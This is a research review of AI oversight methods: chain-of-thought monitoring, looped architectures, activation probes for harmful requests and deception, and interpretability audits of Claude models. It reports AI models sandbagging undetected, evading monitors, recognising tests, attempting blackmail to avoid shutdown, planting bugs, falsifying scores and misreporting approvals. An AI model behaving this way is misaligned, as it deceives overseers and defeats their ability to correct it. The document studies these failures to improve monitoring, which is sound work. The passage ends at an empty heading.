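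The largest recorded jump in what a model can solve in one forward pass came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of this ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used competition mathematics problems. The institute expresses the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time as a length of time, which was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. It warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

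*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test that avoids that worry by using randomly generated problems. Each problem is a long list of updates to a few variables, such as *b* = *b* − *d* followed by *d* = *a* + 1, and the model must give one final value with no written reasoning. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts. All the models did worse when the updates were restricted to swaps or to operations that make such shortcuts harder, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

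*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's advantage over GPT-4 in the first version of the test is much larger than its added depth would suggest. Training must affect how well a model uses its depth, and some of Astra's advantage may also come from remaining shortcuts. More and more tasks can therefore fit into a single pass even if a developer holds depth nearly constant.

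Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But an AI system that already controls something important might do serious damage with one short command.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known evidence against trusting written reasoning comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone relying on the written reasoning alone would usually have missed why the model chose its answer.

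The evaluation organisation METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a monitor needs only enough information to catch misbehaviour, which is less than a full account of the model's reasoning. METR's experiments suggested that the text might provide enough. They used settings in which a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' summary, models struggled to evade a monitor while still performing well.

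Both results fit the serial-depth argument. Copying an answer from a hint takes very little computation, so the information can travel from the prompt to the answer in one forward pass. A complicated task is harder to do without written reasoning. But models can do more without it as they improve, so a hint that needed written working in 2025 may not need it now.

### When the answer is fixed

A written chain of thought is of little use to a monitor if the model reached its answer beforehand. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether this happens in nine open models, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They gave the models three worked examples, then trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and position.

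Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The best probe for B, which takes only one addition, was right 50.5% of the time. Once the model was writing its steps, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%, and each value usually became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. The other models behaved similarly. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, its value never became easy to read.

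A probe can miss information that a model uses, so Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from one problem into a run on another. They found that the final answer to these problems depended on the written steps. Replacing activations in those steps could change the answer, especially late in the chain, while replacing activations in the problem statement could not.

But the models date from 2024, the sums involve single digits, and the models were prompted to work step by step. Kudo and colleagues also did not examine whether activations before the chain of thought affected its content. A model with Astra's abilities might finish a sum like this before writing anything, and researchers could use the same probes to check whether it does.

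### How well monitors do

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests monitorability with three kinds of benchmarks. The monitor must detect whether someone altered the prompt, identify which reasoning steps led to a correct answer, or predict a property of the response. The researchers know the truth in each case, so they can score the monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a less demanding method, in which a language model rates how legible the text is and how much of the expected reasoning it covers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such checks useful but too weak to certify anything, since text can be coherent and seem complete without containing what an overseer needs.

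Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's standard tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a substantial decrease. This held at most output lengths, even for monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI also ran tests that push the model to evade detection:

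| What Astra had to do | How the monitor did |
|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, knowing that a monitor reads its reasoning but not its actions | Caught far fewer attacks than the 100% it caught when Astra didn't know |
| Deliberately get dangerous-knowledge questions wrong and hide it | Caught fewer than 11% of cases, against nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Secretly solve a long mathematics problem during a coding task | Always detected the mathematics |

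In the mathematics test, OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so Astra could not solve them in one pass. Getting a multiple-choice question wrong takes almost no reasoning. The monitor succeeded on the mathematics problems, as expected from the serial-depth argument, but failed on the multiple-choice questions, where the argument gives no reason to expect success. OpenAI interprets the results similarly and reports no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

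The success counts for slightly less because OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and in real use nobody can tell a monitor what the hidden task is.

Some successful attacks on the planted target contained no chain of thought, only a series of commands, even when Astra was set to reason at length. This doesn't refute the argument, because a command is also written text, and its output returns to the model as input. Long computations can therefore pass through commands just as they pass through reasoning. A monitor that also read the actions caught every attack on this target, but in one sabotage test, a monitor with the same access let a harmful code change through.

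Models' written reasoning is also becoming less legible. Models learn the ordinary meanings of tokens from human-written text, but later training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep their reasoning readable. The UK institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It also found that Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although this control weakened considerably over longer stretches.

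### Write everything, or look inside

Some researchers conclude from results like these that models should do as little computation as possible outside the text, and a few would ban architectures that allow long hidden computation. Others expect much of the computation to stay hidden whatever developers do, and want better monitors for activations.

Nobody expects a model to put all of its computation into words. The model does a large amount of computation when it reads the prompt, before it writes the first token of its reply. If that computation already determines the answer, making the model write an explanation produces text that looks like reasoning but played no part in the result.

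How a model stores information also limits what its chain of thought can include. Sonnet 4.5, for example, seems to use one representation of line length to place line breaks and another to report the length. If told to write everything down, the model would presumably draw only on the second. At best, the text could cover the information the model can verbalize, which is not everything it uses.

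Activation monitors don't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, but they also have gaps. The Jacobian lens, for example, misses some concepts, reports others that aren't there, and shows little about who did what to whom. The two proposals are compatible, though, because keeping hidden computation short limits how much an activation monitor has to find, even if the written reasoning never becomes complete. OpenAI, which has built its monitoring around the chain of thought, concludes from Astra's results that other auditing methods are now important.

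### Models that reason in vectors

A standard transformer discards almost all of its final vector when it picks a token. While reasoning, a model with Meta's COCONUT design feeds that vector back in as the next input instead of picking a token. Each such step adds a full forward pass to the hidden chain. For the 60-layer example above, 500 steps would increase the depth from 5,160 to about 2.6 million.

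A *looped* transformer is a milder change. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one that repeats the same block of layers before producing each token, as many times as the user chooses.

| Design | What happens to the argument |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Reasoning longer than one pass must go through text |
| Layers looped a fixed number of times | The same, but more reasoning fits before anything must be written |
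| Reasoning in vectors | A model can reason at length and write nothing |
| Memory that stores activations between conversations | Hidden reasoning can continue from one conversation to the next without limit |

This stopped being hypothetical when the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses looping. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm and OpenAI's reply that it had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model might also need to write less. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear. They say Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because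 those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to factors unrelated to architecture.

A small limit on loops per token may not keep hidden computation shallow, depending on how the model stores what later positions read. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but saves memory by keeping only five storage slots, so that the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop at the next token then reads the output of the previous token's sixth loop, and the model can continue to the sixth loop again and pass that result on. Over 1,000 tokens, this allows a chain of 6,000 loops, even though no token gets more than ten and the tokens themselves could be filler. Geiping and colleagues describe this kind of sharing in their own model. There is no public evidence that Astra does it, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine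 the bounded depth* notes that Pachocki's statement doesn't specify whether the depth is per token or for the whole text.

Feeding the final vector back into the first layer would also change which layers can use a piece of information. In a standard transformer with 60 layers, only layers 59 and 60 can directly read information that first appears in layer 58. With feedback, all 60 layers could use it on the next step. This would make it easier for the model to broadcast information, and also to reason at length without producing text that anyone could read.

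The vectors might still be readable with the right tools. In one experiment, researchers trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to reason in six vectors before answering. One problem described a team of 3 that recruits 5 new members, and each member then recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth.

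To check that the model used these values, the researchers replaced the two vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy held up when those problems had the same intermediate values and fell when they had different ones. Replacing the fifth vector occasionally changed the answer to the one the new value implied, though much more often than a random vector did. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the prompt, the model almost never answered correctly, but supplying the right intermediate values brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

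So giving up written reasoning doesn't automatically make a model unreadable, but this was a favourable case. The problems all had the same structure, so the researchers knew which values to look for. The model had also learned to solve problems in words and in vectors at the same time, and its training pushed the two to agree at the point of answering. Training a model only on whether its final answer is correct would not push its vectors to stay close to words in this way.

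## Why a probe's success depends on where information is spread

A monitor that checks the activations in every conversation has to use little compute, and probes need almost none. Google uses them on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has built one into the system that stops Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Probes for deception have been less reliable, and can be almost perfect on one dataset and worse than guessing on another.

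### From labelled examples to an alarm

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe that flags conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, and discarded those that could be classified from a few words alone. Then they recorded the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

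McKenzie and colleagues' simplest probes give each token a score, **w**·**h** + *b*, where **h** is the token's activation and **w** and *b* are learned in training. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one score for the text. They compared six rules. The best were the plain mean and two weighted averages, one that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens and one (an *attention probe*) that learns how to weight the tokens. Using only the last token worked poorly.

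The developer also has to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Many studies skip this step and report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with a threshold that allowed a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 conversations. A probe like this is more useful as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger model.

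### What breadth changes

Suppose a model represents a property by adding *y***a** to the activation, where *y* is +1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent. Subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples gives a probe along **a**. If the model adds *y***a**′ instead in another context, the gap between the probe's scores for the two groups is proportional to **a**·**a**′. The gap is unchanged if **a**′ equals **a** and zero if the two are at right angles.

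A component's weights are fixed, so if it uses the property in both legal questions and recipes, the property has to lie in roughly the same direction each time. A probe trained on a direction that many components read should therefore work in new contexts. It should also work at many layers, though perhaps not with the same weights, since the lens directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* change gradually with depth. If the property is only used locally, the developer has to get the layer, the position and the context right. A probe could miss the signal by reading one layer too late, after another component has cancelled it, or a few tokens too early, before an attention head has copied it.

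Breadth doesn't guarantee that training will find the shared direction, because something else may distinguish the training examples more clearly. Let the topic *q*, also +1 or −1, add 2*q***b** to the activation, where **a** and **b** have length 1 and are at right angles. If every positive training example is about one topic and every negative example about the other, the probe points along **a** + 2**b**, and its score is

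*y* + 4*q*

On the training data the score is always 5 or −5, so the probe looks perfect. If the topic is unrelated to the property in a new setting, the AUROC falls to 0.75 even without noise. If the topics are reversed, so that *q* = −*y*, the score is −3*y* and the AUROC is 0. The model represents the property along **a** in all three cases, and any number of components could read it there.

### One strong token or a thousand weak ones

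How many positions carry a signal determines which pooling rule works. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each token's score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean score has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. A signal of 5 at one token raises the mean by 0.005, or 0.16 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect. A signal of 0.2 at every token raises it by 0.2, or 6.3 standard deviations.

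The other obvious rule is to take the highest token score. To limit false alarms to 1% over 1,000 tokens, each token can have only about a 0.001% chance of crossing the threshold, which puts the threshold near 4.26. A token with a signal of 5 crosses it 77% of the time. A signal of 0.2 on every token raises each token's chance to only about 0.0024%.

| Signal | Caught by the mean, at 1% false alarms | Caught by the maximum, at 1% false alarms |
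|---|---|---|
| 5 at one token | 1.5% | 77% |
| 0.2 at every token | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 2 at ten tokens in a row | 4.5% | 12% |

Both rules do badly in the last case. Averaging over every window of ten tokens and taking the highest average would catch about 98%.

Noise in real text is correlated across tokens. A legal document, for example, might raise the score at every token. If every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean would rise to about 0.32. A signal of 0.2 at every token would then move the mean by only 0.63 standard deviations, and averaging would catch less than 5% of cases. Correlation would affect the maximum rule much less. Positive correlation tends to lower the highest noise score slightly, so the rule could even use a lower threshold.

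Long texts can make both the mean and the maximum of a probe's token scores less reliable. If a hundred tokens in a million carry a signal five times the standard deviation of the independent noise, they shift the mean by only half of its standard deviation. A threshold for the maximum that was set on 1,000-token texts would almost always give a false alarm on a text a thousand times as long.

### Production probes and long inputs

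In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe encountering both problems at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short requests and conversations. They chose thresholds on short texts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. In one test, they hid harmful requests before, after or among whole code repositories. These inputs could approach a million tokens.

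| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum scores, one version | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum scores, version with more parts | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

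Largely as expected from the example, averaging loses the attack among the harmless tokens, while taking the maximum finds it but can also raise many false alarms. Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the window-based probe for their further experiments. Pooling solved the problem of length, but this probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

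Anthropic's probe averages over neighbouring tokens as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained it to watch Claude's answers as the model writes them. Their labels covered whole exchanges, although an answer that ends up harmful may begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to be suspicious of the innocent part. They therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at position *t* by

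exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ)

where *z* is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions *u*. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe pays little penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score.

One probe reads all of the model's layers together, with separate weights for each. It missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. The extra layers would add nothing if each layer held a clean copy of the same information, so the layers must contain either different evidence or noisy copies whose errors partly cancel. This experiment doesn't show which.

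In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability.

Both companies' probes have a relatively easy task, because a request for help with an attack usually contains words about the attack. Detecting lies is harder, because a lie and an honest answer can look exactly alike.

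### Reading a chain of thought token by token

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) probed seven reasoning models' activations over the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Averaged over models and kinds of training data, the AUROC was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone. The last-token probe's output, a probability, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

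Maximum and mean pooling did about equally well, which suggests that the signal is neither confined to one token nor spread faintly over all of them. The comparison with the 1,000-token example is only approximate, though, because this probe takes the maximum of each internal feature before it computes a score.

The probe may mostly be detecting harmful subject matter. A version trained only to recognise harmful content in existing datasets predicted the models' own behaviour nearly as well as one trained on that behaviour. A harder test is the 3% to 12% of cases in which the written reasoning and the response conflicted on harm. At a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught about 40% of those cases.

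On a second safety dataset, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.31 for one Gemma 4 model and 0.46 for another. A second classifier, which used the rise and fall of the same probe's score during the prompt and reasoning, reached 0.80 and 0.84 without training on the new dataset. The probe's output still contained useful information, though its overall score had become misleading.

The best pooling rule also depends on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the mean gave an AUROC of up to 0.77 and the last token 0.69. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, the last token was best, at 0.88. In this dataset, the sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and usually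 differed only in their final word, so averaging diluted the difference. Sycophancy in ordinary conversation may well be spread over more of the reply.

### Deception probes in new settings

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training examples presented the same true statement as the model's own words under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe was trained to identify which instruction the model had received, using only the activations on the statement. It excluded the last five tokens so that it couldn't simply rely on whether the completed statement was true.

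Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in different situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. We would expect this if the model had a broad representation of deception, although the probe also fired on some honest responses.

Later tests are less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma-2-9B and ten deception datasets, and the average AUROC was 0.69. It was 0.98 when the model was instructed to convince someone of something false, but 0.37 on a dataset where pressure led the model to contradict facts it had learned. Probes trained on each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so lying and honest examples were easy to separate once a probe had been trained on that kind of example.

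The researchers also trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices matter. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer only 2.7%. This suggests that, for this model, changing the context is a bigger problem than choosing a slightly wrong layer. It doesn't show that the direction stays the same across layers, because the researchers tried three layers and fitted each probe to its own layer. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the result on the pressure dataset from 0.37 to 0.70, though the researchers picked them after seeing the test results.

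The layer mattered more in *Beyond Liars' Bench* by Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), which tested Mistral-Small-3.1-24B a fifth and two-thirds of the way through its layers. Moving to the deeper layer raised a standard probe's AUROC from 0.40 to 0.56 when the model denied knowing a user's gender, and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 when the model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was about 0.14 at both layers, so the probe usually ranked responses in the wrong order. In the topic example, the same pattern appears when a correlate becomes associated with the opposite label.

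Moustafa and colleagues compared the probe's average of 0.47 with 0.93 for probes trained within each dataset. But those probes read a different position, the end of a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive. Some of the improvement could come from the change in position, because the model may have gathered information there that was scattered across its earlier reply.

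A cleaner comparison keeps the layer and pooling fixed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play in which Llama-3.1-8B had a reason to lie, always using the average activation in layer 15. They then trained new probes on the target datasets, restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

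| Test | Probe trained on role-play | New probe within the 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a false account | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, writing a report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The first probe therefore had access to the information needed to separate the examples. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled target examples to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, a probe that learned its weights only from the role-play data reached 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on the deliberate failures. The role-play data was enough to learn the right weights once the target examples had been used to exclude the distracting directions.

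Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that Llama-3.3-70B has truth directions that range from general to domain-specific. Probes for facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics worked well on one another's datasets but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Transfer to sycophancy was better in the base model (0.74) than in the chat model (0.62), so further training can weaken a probe that used to work.

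All of these figures depend on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't yet have examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that plays a liar on request may not be doing the same thing as a model that deceives someone for its own reasons.

### Information elsewhere, or a correlate

A probe can fail in a new setting because the model holds the information at another layer or position, or in another form. It can also fail because it learned to detect something that happened to accompany the property in training, rather than the property itself. Reading from more layers or pooling better may fix the first problem, but the second requires different training examples.

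Probes trained to detect harmful requests can learn a correlate of harmfulness instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. They then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions, but rewording those versions removed most of the false alarms. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original kind of data, so a probe could score almost as high there without learning anything deeper.

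A correlate can even make it look as if a model has erased the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so nothing in that probe's training data separates them. With rivals they are opposites, like the property and the topic when *q* = −*y*. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many examples, and the model only had to retain a bit stated in the prompt, but the score shows that the information was still there.

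Retraining the probe at the same layer and positions is an easy first check. If the new probe works, something useful is present there. But the new probe may itself have learned a correlate, and the model may not use the information the probe reads.

Researchers can use an intervention to tell the two failures apart, starting in the setting where the original probe works. They would push the activations along the probe's direction and change nothing else. If the model becomes more or less honest while its topic and style stay the same, the model uses what the probe detects, and the probe's failure in the new setting suggests that the information is elsewhere. If only the topic changes, the probe was detecting the topic.

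To find where the information went, researchers would patch activations between matched honest and deceptive runs in the new setting. If a patch changes the model's answer but barely changes the probe's score, the patched activations contain information the probe misses.

If pushing the activations along a direction changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. A backup component may have taken over, or the direction may reflect the model's decision to lie without affecting it. In the second case, the direction could still be a useful warning sign.

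Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along their truth directions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions. Still, a direction that works on many datasets may be a mixture of several narrow signals, each used by different parts of the model, so a probe that transfers well doesn't prove that the information is broadcast.

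How much a direction seems to matter can also depend on whether researchers measure the model's judgement or its replies. Bajwa and Poesio's probes detected high-stakes conversations best at layer 20 of 32, but pushing the model's activations along the high-stakes direction worked best at layers 6 to 10, where more layers were left to process the change. On unfamiliar conversations, a strong push at these earlier layers changed the model's judgement of whether a conversation was high-stakes by more than the usual difference between high-stakes and other conversations. But its replies hardly changed, rising from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale of how high-stakes they were.

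## Finding information a model uses but does not state

A probe detects a property that someone chose in advance, but an auditor often doesn't know what a model is leaving out. To establish that a model used information without stating it, the auditor has to show that the information affected what the model did and doesn't appear in anything the model wrote, including the chain of thought. The auditor can confirm that it doesn't appear by reading the text, but needs an intervention to show that it had an effect.

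Swapping "spider" for "ant" passes both tests, but the researchers knew which word to look for, and the answer was a single number. When a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning, an intervention also changes the text, which influences everything the model writes afterwards. This makes it hard to tell whether the information affected the output directly or through the text.

### Recognising a test

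Developers particularly want to know whether a model has recognised a safety test, because it may behave better when it has. Models' own statements are a poor guide to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Asking afterwards doesn't establish that the model recognised the test during the interaction, because the question itself may prompt the idea.

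*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies this using a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

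The researchers then ablated the lens directions for 28 such tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every position in the middle layers. They sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario, with and without the ablation. The share of responses whose reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7%). Most of the remaining responses still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was not the only reason for the model's good behaviour.

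In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives a more mundane explanation, which is that the ablation may only stop the model from writing certain words. A model that has written "this is clearly a test" is likely to act as if it is being tested, and one that can't write it may reach a different conclusion. The concept would then affect behaviour through the text, and a monitor reading the chain of thought would have seen it. Nanda suspects that banning the words from the output would also have made the model mention the test much less often.

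Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original responses, even when it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports this. About 52 of the 180 original responses didn't mention a test, compared with about 175 after the ablation. If all 13 blackmail attempts were among those 175, the rate was 7.4%. At that rate, the original 52 would include about four attempts on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 2%. This treats the responses as independent, although they came from only six prompts. The 52 also weren't a random selection, and the model may not have mentioned a test when it had an easy reason to refuse.

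The ablated tokens included "testing" but not "test", the word the model typically used, which is another small reason to doubt that the effect is only about words. But the directions for the two words probably overlap a good deal, so the ablation may have suppressed both.

One further experiment could ban the words from the output and leave the activations alone. Another could ablate the directions only while the model reads the emails, without restricting what it writes. If blackmail rose in the second experiment but not in the first, the recognition must have affected the model's behavior without being stated. A third experiment could remove 28 unrelated directions to check whether the damage itself makes the model less careful.

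The 7% could also underestimate what the model would do if it believed the scenario. *No Space Like J-Space*, a commentary on the paper, suggests that some recognition of the test may be automatic and therefore survive the ablation.

### Readings from real audits

Most of the audit evidence comes from readings without interventions. In one case, an automated auditor invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it liked, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described interpretability progress that it had made up. Within the false results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda, who had not thought of that explanation when first reading the transcript,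 was very impressed.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe four cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Words in the lens readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changed course, then "fake" at the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation" while typing the false values, "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to |
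| Corrected a tool's wrong output without saying so | "hiding" as it called the tool, "secret" after the output arrived |
| Had a subagent approve an action, then presented the approval as a human's | "fake" and "fraud" while writing the message, "unsafe" while acting |

The words are useful evidence about what the model represented. For example, "manipulation" beside a falsified number makes a typing error a less likely explanation. But nobody removed these concepts to see whether the model would have acted differently, so the words could describe an action the model had already chosen for other reasons. The researchers also picked the cases after the model had misbehaved. Nanda regards the cases as circumstantial evidence that the lens could help to monitor for deception, and expects many false positives.

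The tool case shows how easily such words can mislead. "Hiding" appeared before the wrong output arrived, and the researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied what seems to be the same behaviour in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they asked Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and gave it a calculator that returned 492, the model reported 491.

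Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, which describes activations in sentences, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the calculator's. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. They therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. A reader who saw only the words "hiding" and "secret" might have concluded that it was planning to deceive.

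### Two models with known faults

Deliberately misaligned models are a better test because researchers know what there is to find. Gurnee and colleagues examined one that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues had then rewarded the model in coding environments where cheating was possible, and it learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

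The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. When they made the reply begin with "I", the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" at that word. A comparison model that had received neither the documents nor the coding rewards showed "code", "request" and "prompt".

However, deception words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it was rewarded for cheating. The readout might therefore reflect a subject the model had recently read a lot about, rather than an intention to sabotage this function. Nanda was not particularly impressed, arguing that broad misalignment of this kind is probably easy to detect anyway.

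Marks and colleagues trained the second model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 lens words at the start of its replies, both for a request for banana bread, where the model tends to add chocolate, and for "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for any prompt in a model without the hidden objective, and neither appeared when the logit lens was used on the misaligned model.

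Nanda considers this result much more impressive, because many researchers had needed some time to uncover the objective. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to notice them in a list that mostly contained words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Nanda also warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make a deliberately altered model easier to read than a naturally misaligned one. Since "reward" appears even when the model is multiplying two numbers, its presence doesn't show which answers the objective influenced. A direct test would be to remove the two directions and check whether the chocolate disappears from the recipe.

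### An objection the model does not voice

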